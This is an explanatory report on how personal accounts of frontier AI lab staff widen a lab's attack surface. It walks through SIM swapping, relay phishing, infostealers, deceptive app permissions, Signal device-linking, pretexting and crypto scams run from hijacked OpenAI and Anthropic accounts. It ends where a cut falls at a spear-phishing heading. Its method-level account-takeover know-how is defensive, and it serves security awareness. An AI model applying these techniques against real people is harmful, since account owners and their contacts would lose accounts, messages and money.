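# Personal accounts of AI lab staff as a security risk to frontier labs

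## What is a personal account, and how is it tied to the lab?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their staff work through accounts that the lab issues and controls, such as company email and accounts on internal code servers. Staff also have personal accounts, which they own and administer themselves. These include private email, X, the messaging app Signal and sometimes GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The lab cannot reset the password on a personal account, see who has logged in to it or shut it down. If an attacker gains the ability to act as the account's owner, which is called account takeover, the lab may not find out until long afterward.

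Whether that matters to the lab depends on its attack surface. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. For a lab, that boundary is hard to draw. If a researcher's home browser stores a password for the lab's systems, an attacker can try to enter through it even though the lab does not own the browser. An attacker could also use a well-known researcher's X account to send a colleague a message that will look genuine. A grocery account with its own password and no link to anything else adds almost nothing to the attack surface. The surface therefore includes accounts the lab does not run, to the extent that they link to people or systems inside it.

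Those links differ from person to person, so an invented researcher, Lena, will serve as an example.

### Three kinds of account

Some of Lena's accounts are purely private: her email, X, Signal and a cloud drive with photos and tax papers. Her employer has no say over them and does not know that most of them exist.

Other personal accounts are professional. On LinkedIn, GitHub and Hugging Face (a site where researchers publish models and datasets), a researcher appears under her own name with the lab's name beside it, but she alone holds the login. The division between what is hers and what is the lab's can be unclear. GitHub notes in its documentation that many people use one personal account for both open-source projects and paid employment. Even where a company has its own central login, staff still sign in to GitHub with their personal accounts, which GitHub then links to their company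 identities. An employer can instead create "managed" accounts and control their settings, but these cannot contribute to public projects. GitHub's *About moving your work to an organization* tells users to do such work from a personal account, so a researcher at a lab that publishes open-source code may well need both.

Connected accounts have standing access to other services. For example, Lena has let her AI assistant read her cloud drive, so anyone who controls the assistant can read the drive too. This category overlaps with the other two, because both private accounts and accounts issued for work become connected when someone links them to another service.

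### Logging in, staying in and getting back in

Anyone who learns a password can use it, so many services also ask for a second proof, such as a code, a prompt on a phone or a physical key. This is called multi-factor authentication. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which US federal agencies must follow and others use as a benchmark, define three levels of login security. The lowest accepts a password alone. The middle level requires two distinct factors, and the service must offer at least one option that resists phishing, which means tricking a user into handing over a login. The top level requires a cryptographic key that cannot leave the device holding it.

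A code sent by text message does not resist phishing, since a user can type it into a fake site. Passkeys and security keys do, because they tie the credential cryptographically to the real site's address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. Some passkeys sync between a user's devices for convenience, and NIST bars those from its top assurance level because the key can leave the device.

After a login, the site stores a session token in the browser so that the user stays signed in. Anyone who copies the token may be able to skip the login, including the second factor. Short sessions limit the damage, but Lena, like many people, has not signed out of her private email in months. NIST recommends that sessions last no more than 30 days at its lowest assurance level and 24 hours at the middle one. At the highest level, it requires sessions to end within 12 hours and recommends ending them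 after 15 idle minutes.

Single sign-on and app permissions both let one account open another. With single sign-on, many services accept the same login, often through a "Sign in with Google" button. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021), a study of how online accounts depend on each other, gives the example of a travel account that opens with no further check once someone is logged in to the linked Gmail account. An app permission, or OAuth grant, lets an outside app act on an account without the password. Lena's assistant reads her drive this way.

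Services also offer account recovery, because people forget passwords and lose phones. The service sends a reset link to an email address, or a code to a phone number, and whoever receives it gets in. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) calls a recovery method a backdoor when a particular attacker can use it to get into an account, either directly or through a connected account, but could not get in through the normal login alone. Whether a method is a backdoor therefore depends on the attacker. Recovery by text message is a backdoor for someone who can persuade the phone company to move the account holder's number to a new SIM card, but not for someone who only has a stolen password.

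There is a simple way to score this. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) gives each login method a security value and combines the values by two rules. Where a login needs both A and B, the attacker has to defeat the harder one, so the score is the maximum. Where A or B will do, the attacker picks the easier one, so the score is the minimum:

- score(A and B) = max(score A, score B)
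- score(A or B) = min(score A, score B)

If a password rates 1 for security, a security key 3 and a text message 1, an account that requires both the password and the key scores max(1, 3) = 3. If the owner can also recover the account by text message, the score drops to min(3, 1) = 1, and the key adds no protection against anyone who can intercept a text.

### Lena's accounts as a graph

The same body of research uses account access graphs to show a whole setup at once. In Hammann and colleagues' version, each node is an account, device or credential, and an arrow from one node to another means that control of the first gives control of the second. Lena's graph has eight nodes and seven arrows.

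| From | To | What makes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Private email | Recovery code by text message |
| Private email | X | Password-reset link |
| Private email | GitHub | Password-reset link |
| Private email | AI assistant | Single sign-on |
| AI assistant | Cloud drive | App permission |
| Browser profile | Private email | Session token, since she stays signed in |
| Browser profile | Saved work passwords | The browser's password store |

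The browser profile is the most dangerous node because following the arrows from it leads to six of the seven other nodes. It gives access to the saved work passwords and the private email. The email leads to X, GitHub and the assistant, and the assistant leads to the drive. The phone number also leads to the private email, so it reaches five nodes, all of these except the saved work passwords. The open email session may not give full control, because an email provider may ask for the password again before allowing changes to settings. That hardly slows the attacker, who only has to read the reset links as they arrive.

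Lena could remove an arrow by deleting her phone number as a recovery method, or by signing out of her private email in that browser and staying signed out. The table shows how many other nodes each starting point reaches.

| Starting point | All seven arrows | No phone-to-email arrow | No browser-to-email arrow | Neither arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser profile | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Phone number | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
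| Private email | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting the phone number makes it harmless, but the browser profile still reaches the most nodes. Signing out of the email instead cuts the browser profile's reach from six nodes to one, and the phone number then reaches the most. After both changes, the private email reaches the most nodes, so its login is the next thing to protect.

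The count gives every node equal weight, but the lab cares most about the saved work passwords, which are the one node the browser profile can still reach. Signing out of her private email therefore helps Lena a great deal but, on this graph, does nothing for her employer. The lab would rather she kept work passwords out of that browser. Alternatively, it could require a security key at work, so that an attacker would need the key as well as a stolen password. If Lena also adds a security key to her GitHub account, a reset link alone no longer opens it, unless GitHub offers her a weaker way to recover it.

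Removing links between accounts can lock people out of them. Radomirović (2025) observes in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that attackers have exploited some combinations of links to take over accounts and steal cryptocurrency, while the absence of other combinations has left people unable to reach accounts they depended on. One person whom Hammann and colleagues interviewed lost a phone number after moving between countries and was locked out of both email accounts for 30 days as a result.

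Real setups are larger and more complicated than Lena's. Hammann and colleagues drew the graphs of 20 people and found between 30 and 59 nodes in each. This is probably an undercount, because the interviewers did not try to list everything. In 14 of the 20 graphs, a device was the most central node, meaning the one involved in the largest share of ways into everything else. In eight of those 14, the device was the phone. All but two people relied on text messages somewhere as a second factor or for recovery, and almost half had phones that displayed incoming texts on the lock screen, where a thief could read a code without unlocking the phone. Seven people had loops in their graphs. In three cases, two email accounts served as each other's recovery address, so anyone who got into one could get into the other.

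The participants were young (25.5 on average), and the researchers recruited them in early 2020 through a research platform and posters on two university campuses. Staff at AI labs may use security keys more often, and passkeys have spread since 2020, so the percentages are weak evidence about a lab. The participants also did not know how their own accounts were connected and underrated the most important ones, which is probably true of lab staff too.

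### Who would want them

Criminals after money would want Lena's X account so they could try to defraud her followers in her name, and her email because it could get them into her financial accounts. State-backed groups want what she knows and what she can access, including research secrets (unpublished methods, results, code and plans that would help a rival) and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). With a full copy of the weights, they could run the model. A competitor would also find the research secrets useful, and could pass them off as its own work more easily than a copied model. People with a grudge against AI, the company or Lena herself may only want to embarrass or frighten her, and private messages and a home address are enough for that.

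There is evidence that most of these groups are active. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals among those the company caught using its model Claude in cyber operations, but this doesn't show how often they target lab staff. The evidence on competitors comes from the company's own warnings. Its safety policy, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, names corporate espionage teams among the attackers it plans for. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), its stock-market filing warns that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees. As for people with grudges, The American Prospect reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was stepping up its monitoring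 of domestic opponents. The magazine treats this mainly as surveillance of dissent, so it is better evidence of the company's worry than of the size of the threat.

Any office worker might have a graph like Lena's, but lab staff differ partly because strangers know who they are. Researchers sign papers, speak at conferences and build large followings, so an attacker can find out who works on what without breaking into anything. An attacker can also impersonate someone with a familiar name without taking over their account. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* that hackers posed as an Anthropic employee to approach US policy researchers.

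Lab staff are also rich, and this is public knowledge. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and listed its shares on November 19. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that nearly all of them were millionaires on paper, with up to 2,800 worth more than $10 million and 600 early employees worth more than $100 million. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) puts the last group at 400 or more. These estimates come from models of how shares are divided among employees, and shares are harder to steal than cryptocurrency. But a thief choosing targets can now use the employer listed on a LinkedIn page as a fair guide to wealth.

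Lab staff have access to information worth stealing. A lab's private code sits behind staff logins and company systems, but outsiders can sometimes get past these. The security firm Hacktron AI did so at OpenAI in a test described in International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Some information is never stored on a server. A researcher remembers which experiments failed and which direction the team has dropped, and may mention this to a friend on Signal.

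## How do attackers take over personal accounts?

Lena's graph shows which accounts give access to others, but an attacker still has to get into the first one. Most methods target one step of the login: the password, the code on her phone, the session token or the recovery route. Others get Lena herself to approve the attacker's access instead of attacking the login, and a passkey doesn't stop them.

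### Passwords and infostealers

The easiest method is to try a password that Lena has used on another site. Criminals who break into a website often publish or sell its list of email addresses and passwords, and others then run software that tries each pair on many other services. Lena sees nothing, or at most an alert about a login from an unfamiliar place. If every account has its own password, one leaked from a site won't open her other accounts. A second factor, even a code sent by text message, also stops someone who has only the password.

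An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and files from a device. If Lena runs it once, the attacker gets the contents of her browser profile, the most dangerous node on her graph. The session tokens are the worst loss, because even a passkey doesn't protect an account once someone has copied its session token. Changing the password may not help either if old sessions stay valid, so Lena would have to use a clean device to sign out of every session.

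Attackers often disguise such programs as AI products to get people to run them. In June 2026 Microsoft described several recent campaigns that used the names of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek. None of the campaigns involved a breach at the AI companies. One began on April 24, 2026, within hours of the Chinese lab DeepSeek previewing its V4 model. Someone set up a GitHub project under the model's name, with DeepSeek's logo and the model's real benchmark scores, and offered a download that installed an infostealer. DeepSeek had not put an official V4 project on GitHub, so the fake had little competition in search results. When Microsoft searched Google four days later for the model's weights on GitHub, the fake project and two copies of it were three of the top four results.

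Many AI researchers would run that search on release day, though Microsoft doesn't say how many of the victims were researchers. A careful researcher could have spotted the fake, because the project contained no model code and one author had made all its changes in a short period.

Another campaign was much larger and less selective. On March 13, 2026, a single run targeted more than 66,000 devices with a fake AI plugin for watching free films. The attackers had signed the malware with a fraudulently obtained Microsoft certificate, so its valid signature did not prove it was safe. Microsoft thinks most of the devices were home computers rather than company ones. That still matters to a lab, because a researcher's private email is likely to be open on their home computer.

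### Getting past the second factor

SIM swapping defeats codes sent by text message. The attacker tricks Lena's mobile provider into moving her number to a SIM card the attacker controls, then requests a recovery code from every service that has her number on file. Her own phone loses its connection, which she could easily mistake for a network fault. Her best defence is to use an authenticator app or a passkey instead of text codes, and to turn off recovery by text. Her provider may also let her lock the number against transfers.

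Attackers have also used SIM swaps on executives to get into company systems. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*, a British hacker and his associates carried out SIM swaps on at least three executives of a Manhattan cryptocurrency company in spring 2019. After one of the swaps, they got into several company accounts and systems, and about a day later they stole roughly $794,000 worth of cryptocurrency. They also used SIM swaps to take over a TikTok account with millions of followers and a public figure's Snapchat account. They copied private images from the Snapchat account and threatened to release them.

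Moving from text-message codes to an authenticator app protects against SIM swaps but not relay phishing, which security companies call "adversary-in-the-middle". The attacker sets up a fake login page that relays traffic between an employee and the real site. When the employee enters their password and the code from their phone, the real site accepts both and issues a session token. The attacker copies the token as it passes through and can use it to access the account.

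The login looks ordinary to Lena except for the web address. Her password manager may not fill in the password, which is a useful clue if she doesn't override it. A passkey or security key blocks this method unless the attacker can get the site to accept a weaker login.

Microsoft saw what was probably a relay attack aimed at Claude users from April 20 to 22, 2026. The attackers emailed people at more than 2,000 organisations, 62% of them in the United States, and information technology was the most affected industry. They posed as Anthropic and told recipients that their Claude accounts had broken its rules and that they needed to appeal. The appeal form led through two Claude-branded pages to a final page that had gone offline by the time Microsoft looked. Microsoft concluded from how the attackers had built the rest of the chain that victims most likely ended up at an imitation of Microsoft's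 own sign-in page. If so, the attackers used Anthropic's name to collect Microsoft logins, many of them presumably for work.

A separate ChatGPT-themed campaign sent as many as 100,000 emails in one day to people in Switzerland, Austria and South Africa. It collected credit card details rather than logins, so it indicates how widely criminals use AI brands but not how many accounts they take over.

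### Approving an app: the Coyier case

*The Idiot Files* (Coyier, 2026) describes how the web developer Chris Coyier lost control of his X account in November 2026 without giving anyone his password. He works on CodePen, a site for writing and sharing web code, which had just launched some AI features. Someone messaged him on X to congratulate him on the launch and suggest a collaboration with OpenAI. The sender's profile listed a senior sales and marketing job at OpenAI and had a verification badge, a decent number of followers, and a believable LinkedIn page to match.

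The sender proposed a meeting and gave a link to Calendly, a popular booking service. Coyier confirmed that the address was calendly.com and picked a time. The booking then sent him back to X, where he approved an app when prompted. That let whoever controlled the app post as him, and they soon did so.

Coyier lists two warning signs. X had flagged that the sender's username had changed recently, which can mean that someone has bought or stolen an established account and renamed it. The app also asked for far more permissions than a calendar booking needs, including the power to upload media and to follow or unfollow accounts. He noticed that this was odd, but guessed that someone at OpenAI, under pressure to use AI for everything, had built a homemade tool for tracking contacts. He had replied in the first place because of the lab's name, which also gave him a reason to excuse the permissions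 request.

Friends told him about the posts almost at once. He removed the app's access in his X settings and deleted the posts, but by then a couple of worse ones had gone up and strangers were accusing him of running a scam. When he reported the sender, X replied that the profile had broken no rules.

The usual advice to use a strong password and a security key would not have saved him, because he was already logged in to the real X. Checking the web address only reassured him. He could have stopped the attack only at the approval page. A company can block unknown apps on the Google or Microsoft accounts it issues to staff, but not on their X accounts. Lena can refuse any app she didn't go looking for and occasionally check the list of apps she has already approved. If one turns out to be hostile, she has to remove it from that list, because changing her password may not end its access.

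Coyier doesn't work at a lab, and the damage was modest, but the method doesn't depend on who the victim is. Hijackers have also taken over the X accounts of OpenAI staff.

### Linked devices on Signal and WhatsApp

Signal and WhatsApp let people read their messages on a laptop as well as a phone. To link the laptop, the user scans a QR code with the phone or, on WhatsApp, can type in a short code instead. An attacker who gets a lab employee to scan or type in the attacker's code links the attacker's own device to the employee's account.

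*Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, describes how several hacking groups aligned with the Russian state tricked Signal users into scanning QR codes that linked the attacker's device to their accounts. The groups disguised the codes as group invitations, security alerts or Signal's own instructions. Once a victim had scanned one, every new message went to both the victim and the attacker. This didn't break Signal's encryption, because the attacker's device was now an approved recipient. The Russian military group Sandworm also helped soldiers link Signal accounts on phones they had captured in Ukraine to devices the attackers controlled.

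Victims are unlikely to notice, because their phone keeps working and Black found no central system that could flag a suspicious new device. An attacker might therefore read their messages for a long time. The only trace is an extra entry in the app's list of linked devices. Victims can end the access by checking that list and removing any device they don't recognise. To prevent it, users can link devices only from inside the app, and only after deciding to add one. Lena's caution doesn't fully protect her, because if anyone else in a group chat has an attacker's device linked to their account, the attacker can read that chat too.

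Black expected the technique to spread beyond Ukraine, and it has. By January 2026 attackers had written to almost 14,000 Signal accounts in a single phishing campaign (Reuter, 2026, *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen*), and Signal changed its app in response. In March the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, blamed Russian intelligence services for a global campaign that had got into thousands of messaging accounts. Their warning, *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), lists officials, military personnel, political figures and journalists as targets. In June the US offered $10 million for help identifying or locating members of two Russian state-backed groups (Mendes, 2026, *US offers $10 million to identify hackers targeting Signal and WhatsApp users*). The warning doesn't list AI researchers, but they also discuss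 valuable things on Signal, so it would be no surprise if they were targeted too.

Ordinary criminals use the method too. In *GhostPairing Attacks*, the security company Gen describes a WhatsApp version that it first saw in Czechia. The attackers used an account they already controlled to send a short message about a photo to people who knew the account's owner. A fake Facebook page then gave each victim a code to type into WhatsApp, supposedly to confirm a login, but the code linked the attacker's browser to the victim's account. The attacker could then read past and new messages, write as the victim and send the same photo message to all the victim's contacts.

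Gen found that attackers preferred the typed code to the QR code because most people open the link on the same phone they would need to scan it. Norton's *GhostPairing* warns that two-factor login may not help, because the victim is approving a device rather than logging in. *WhatsApp Scam Hijacks Accounts via Linked Devices Feature* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another such scam in August 2026.

### Recovery, support desks and the platform itself

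The Russian campaign also abused account recovery. The attacker poses as Signal's support team and asks for the verification code and PIN that Signal uses to move an account to a new phone. A victim who shares them loses the account, so this attack is hard to miss, unlike a linked device. Refusing to share the code blocks it, and the FBI (2025) advises against giving a two-factor code to anyone by email, text or messaging app, whoever they claim to be.

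By June 2026 the attackers were asking Signal users for something more useful, the recovery key that unlocks their message backups. The FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) explains that an attacker with this key can read old messages as well as take over the account. The key also stays valid if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, so the attacker could later take over that account too. Generating a new key in the settings protects future backups, but not one the attacker has already downloaded. If a researcher has discussed work on Signal for years, the old messages may be worth more to an attacker than the account.

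Account recovery can also go through a support desk, where a person decides who gets in. The attacker needs a convincing story and some facts about Lena, and may only have to persuade someone who has never met her. Security researchers call this pretexting. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that groups such as Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters often do it by phone. Their targets are usually companies. A SIM swap uses the same method on a phone company. Lena may get a notice that her password or email address has changed, but by then she is probably locked out. She has little control over how well the desk checks callers, though some services let customers add a PIN or turn off weaker kinds of recovery.

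She has even less control if attackers get into the platform itself, as they did at Twitter (now X) on July 15, 2020. According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), the attackers phoned employees and tricked some into giving up their logins. Not all of the first employees they reached had access to the support tools for managing accounts, but their logins let the attackers into internal systems, where they learned how the company worked. The attackers used that knowledge to identify and deceive colleagues who did have access to the tools.

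With those tools they targeted 130 accounts. For 45 of them, they started a password reset, logged in and tweeted. They opened the private messages of 36 accounts and downloaded the full account data of seven. A strong password was no protection, and staff who can reset an account can often remove its second factor as well. Some of the attackers used the accounts to defraud other users, while others sold access. According to the Department of Justice, the British hacker from the SIM-swap case agreed to pay $10,000 for one account. The Twitter breach itself involved no SIM swapping, as the security news site Krebs on Security (2023) points out.

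Only Twitter could stop the attack, partly by blocking many users from tweeting or changing their passwords. Owners can only prepare by keeping little of value in their accounts, for instance by deleting old private messages.

### How common is each method?

Attackers most often try to take over accounts by guessing passwords in bulk. This made up more than 97% of attacks on accounts in Microsoft's figures for early 2025, as reported in Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. The security company SOCRadar, summarising the same data, puts token theft, relay phishing, deceptive app permissions and attacks on the second factor at under 3% combined.

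Those percentages are of little use for predicting which method is most likely to work on Lena. An attacker can use software to try millions of passwords with almost no effort, even though nearly all the tries fail. An attacker targeting her specifically can take the time to set up a fake profile and send her friendly messages for a week.

Counts of successful breaches look very different. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from 2025. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of cases, phishing in 16%, stolen or guessed credentials in 13% and pretexting in 6%. Credentials had previously been the most common route, but Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of their decline is due to Verizon now counting pretexting separately. Of the breaches Microsoft's incident responders handled, 28% began with phishing or other deception.

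Infostealers are harder to count, because the theft often happens long before anyone uses the password. Verizon found that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the previous year. But most organisations would have a recent leak whether or not anyone attacked them, since in the same data the median small organisation had seven credential leaks a year and the median larger one had 20. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* therefore overstates the evidence when it presents the 73% figure as proof that these infections and leaks lead to ransomware.

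These figures all cover organisations, so they would rarely include a hijacked X or Signal account. However, Verizon found that in simulated attacks, people fell for phone calls and text messages at a median rate 40% higher than for email, though the sample was only 35 campaigns. This is relevant to personal accounts because staff use them mostly on phones, where no company filter catches the message first.

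The table lists the login step that each method defeats. The third column assumes that Lena has added a passkey to the account and turned off weaker logins where the service allows it.

| Method | Login step defeated | Does a passkey stop it? | How the owner ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused password | Password | Yes | Change the password and sign out everywhere |
| Infostealer | All of them, by copying the token issued afterwards | No | Move to a clean device, sign out everywhere, change saved passwords |
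| SIM swap | Text-message code or text recovery | Yes, if text recovery is off | Get the number back, then reset each account |
| Relay phishing | Password and one-time code | Yes | Sign out everywhere and change the password |
| Deceptive app permission | None: the owner approves the app | No | Remove the app in the account's settings |
| Deceptive device-linking | None: the owner approves the device | No | Remove the device from the linked list |
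| Recovery code or key given away | Recovery | No | Register the account again and create a new recovery key |
| Deceived support desk | Recovery | No | Prove ownership to the provider |
| Breach of the platform | All of them | No | Only the platform can |

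## What can a fraudster do with a researcher's account?

The best-documented use of a hijacked AI researcher's account is to advertise a fake cryptocurrency. Between June 2023 and September 2024, attackers did this on the X accounts of three people at OpenAI and on one run by the company. They wanted readers' money, and nothing public suggests they were after OpenAI's secrets.

### The OpenAI hijackings

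In June 2023, attackers took over the account of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and used it to promote a token called $OPENAI, which OpenAI had never issued. Their post reportedly reached about 80,000 users in about an hour, though Bloomberg's *OpenAI News Account on X Compromised, Sends Crypto Posts* (2024) describes the takeover only as brief. Even if the figure is right, it is a poor guide to how many people lost money.

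Attackers hijacked two more staff accounts in 2024, those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jason Wei, but reports differ on the dates. Firstpost's *Crypto scammers hack OpenAI’s account on X* (2024), published on September 24, dates both hijackings to three months earlier, which would mean June. Bloomberg, writing a day before, also dates Pachocki's to June but puts Wei's on Sunday, September 22. Bloomberg is probably right, because it was reporting on the previous day and is unlikely to have confused that with an event in June. Firstpost seems to have given Pachocki's date to both. The exact day of Pachocki's hijacking is unclear.

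On the Monday morning after Wei's account was hijacked, a member of OpenAI's security staff sent employees a memo about a recent rise in takeovers of employee accounts, with a guide to securing them. Bloomberg learned of the memo from one unnamed person. There may have been more hijackings than the public heard about, since the memo described a rise and Wei's is the only one known from those weeks. At about 7 pm New York time the same day, posts about a fake token appeared on OpenAI Newsroom, the company's press account. Some users could still see them about an hour later.

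OpenAI could only advise staff about their own accounts, but the Newsroom hijacking shows that a lab can also fail to protect an account it controls.

Nobody has said publicly how the attackers got into the four accounts. Most of the methods described above could explain it, including a SIM swap or a deceptive app permission. Nobody has published the total losses either. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI’s Newsroom X account breached by crypto scammers* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether the Newsroom posts had fooled anyone.

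### How the scheme takes people's money

The Newsroom hijacking, as Firstpost describes it, followed a standard pattern for this kind of fraud:

1. The attackers announce a token. In this case they promised OpenAI's users a share of the first supply, and said that holding the token would bring access to future test programmes.
2. They switch off replies, so that nobody can post a warning underneath.
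3. They link to a copy of the company's website. Here the address combined the word "token" with OpenAI's name, which a reader in a hurry might accept.
4. The site invites visitors to claim their tokens by connecting a crypto wallet, the software that holds the keys to a person's cryptocurrency.
5. The site then asks the wallet for an approval. The victim thinks they are accepting free tokens, but the approval lets the attackers transfer assets out of the wallet.

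Sites of this kind usually don't need login credentials, though Firstpost thought this one was probably after them. Connecting a wallet typically just shows the site the wallet's address and holdings. The theft depends on the approval that follows, so the victim authorises the attack, as Coyier did by approving the app. No bank handles the transfer, so usually no one can reverse it.

The fraudster's main difficulty is getting people to believe the announcement, which a genuine account makes much easier. In March 2023, before the Murati hijacking, scammers were promoting fake OpenAI tokens from stolen Twitter accounts made to look like OpenAI's. Tenable's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT and GPT-4 Used as Lure in Phishing Email, Twitter Scams* (2023) includes an example sent to Zack Abrams, a crypto journalist. The picture, name and blue check mark matched the real account, and only the handle was different.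 Abrams was getting about five such messages a day and knew what to look for. Murati's followers would have found nothing wrong with the handle, because the account was hers. They had also chosen to follow her, so the scammers didn't have to send the post to strangers.

In September 2023 attackers hijacked the X account of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Fortune (2023) put the losses at about $690,000. This is one of the few loss figures available for an individual's account. A machine-learning researcher's account with as many followers would probably earn a thief much less, because many of Buterin's followers own cryptocurrency and are used to connecting wallets to websites.

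### Other labs, and the years since

On December 17, 2024, attackers took over Anthropic's corporate X account and promoted a token called CLAUDE. Shahid (2024) reported in *Anthropic’s X Account Hacked As Scammers Promote Fake ‘CLAUDE’ Token* that the post stayed up for about 30 minutes and that the attackers collected around $100,000. They had reportedly bought 10% of the tokens through several wallets, and sold quickly once other people started buying. This version of the scam requires no copied website or access to victims' wallets, because victims choose to buy a token that soon becomes worthless.

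No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a similar hijacking of a frontier lab staff member's account. This is weak evidence that such hijackings have stopped, because an owner who recovers an account within minutes has little reason to publicise it, and OpenAI's memo became known only because someone told a reporter.

The recent cases that became public involve company accounts. In July 2026 the X accounts of SpaceX and its satellite internet service Starlink reportedly reposted promotions for a crypto token called SCATMAN. SpaceX by then included the AI lab xAI, and the promotions came from an account named Sam Catman, whose badge falsely tied it to SpaceX's AI work. According to *SpaceX and Starlink X Accounts Hacked in Crypto Scam* (Underhill, 2026), the attacker created 10 trillion tokens and sold them all for about $108,000, and a second wallet sold more for about $27,000.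 These sales add up to $135,000, but the article gives a total of nearly $125,000. Neither SpaceX nor X had confirmed the hijacking when the article came out. In October attackers used Microsoft's X account to promote a crypto scheme built around Clippy, its old cartoon office assistant, according to *Microsoft’s X Account Hijacked in Clippy Crypto Scheme* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

In the cases with published figures, attackers made between $100,000 and $700,000. Members of the public lost the money, while the lab or the researcher was embarrassed. The sums were serious for the people who lost them, but small next to what a lab spends on security.

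### Could a false post move markets?

A false announcement about an asset people already trade could do far more damage. The attacker can profit without anyone clicking a link, either by buying the asset beforehand and selling it to people who believe the news, or by betting that the price will fall once the truth comes out.

The clearest example is from January 9, 2024, when attackers used a SIM swap to hijack the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Investors were waiting for the SEC to decide whether to allow funds that hold bitcoin directly to trade on US exchanges. The attackers announced, in the name of the SEC's chair, that the SEC had approved the funds. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 and then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC denied the news.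 Bitcoin was trading at roughly $46,000, so these were moves of about 2% and 4%.

The false post went up at 4:11 pm. SEC staff denied it at 4:26 pm from the X account of the chair, Gary Gensler, but the price had already moved. At 4:42 pm they also posted a notice on the hijacked account. The SEC (2024) believes that the attackers lost access between 4:40 and 5:30 pm, so they may still have been able to post while staff were correcting the record.

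The attack was inexpensive. Eric Council Jr., who carried out the SIM swap with a fake ID at a phone shop, admitted receiving about $50,000 for SIM swaps and got 14 months in prison. The SEC's X account had no multi-factor authentication. X had turned it off in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble logging in, and it stayed off until after the attack.

People believed the post partly because of its timing. The real approval came the next day, after a long wait (McGrath, 2024, *The SEC’s X account got hacked by a 25-year-old*). The post also appeared to come from the only body that could make the decision.

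A lab employee doesn't have the SEC's authority. If a researcher's account announced a merger or a halt to a product, many traders would wait for the company to confirm it, and the company could deny it within minutes. A lab's corporate account is more like the SEC's, and attackers got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's in 2024. But a researcher can be a believable source for some kinds of news. If Pachocki's account had reported a research breakthrough or a dangerous fault in a model, readers would have had reason to take it seriously, because a chief scientist would know about such things.

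There is also evidence that one person's account can move prices. In May 2024 someone hijacked the X account of a pseudonymous crypto investor with about 250,000 followers and posted about two tokens. ForkLog's *Celebrity X Accounts Hacked to Promote Scams* (2024) reported that one briefly rose by 6% and the other by 274%. However, the investor's followers were there for trading ideas, and both tokens were tiny compared with the shares of a large company, whose price takes far more buying to move.

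When attackers hijacked the OpenAI accounts in 2023 and 2024, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, so the fraudsters had to invent something to sell. Anthropic has since listed, raising $81.3 billion in November 2026, and SpaceX raised $75 billion that June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead. Anthropic's private valuation at that point was $965 billion. A 1% fall in the share price of a company that size wipes out almost $10 billion on paper, even if the price recovers within the hour.

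Keeping the profit would be harder than in a token scam. People buy shares through brokers, who must identify their customers, and regulators can look for anyone who placed a large bet just before a false post. Exchanges can also pause trading in a share. A thief who sells an invented token from an anonymous wallet faces fewer of these obstacles, which may be why token scams remain common. An attacker who only wanted to hurt the company wouldn't need to make a profit.

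A lab would have a harder time removing a false post than the SEC did. SEC staff deleted the false post themselves because the account belonged to the SEC. A lab can't delete posts from an employee's personal account, and the employee may be locked out or asleep, so the post could stay up until X removes it. The lab would have to rely on its denial reaching people as fast as the false post did.

No one has yet documented a case of a lab employee's hijacked account moving a share price. An attempt would most likely cause a small move that reverses once the company responds. The risk is greater if the employee is senior and the post concerns something investors already expect. A lab could reduce the risk by always publishing important news on its own website first, so that traders can check posts against it. However, the SEC already had that rule in January 2024, when a false post from its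 hijacked account still moved the price of bitcoin.

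## How are researchers' inboxes and names used in spear-phishing?

A spear-phishing message is written to trick one person or a small group into giving up a login or installing malware. The posts from OpenAI's hijacked X accounts, by contrast, were aimed at anyone who would read them. Attackers send spear-phishing messages to AI lab staff, and they also pose as lab staff to deceive other people.

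### SweetSpecter and OpenAI's staff

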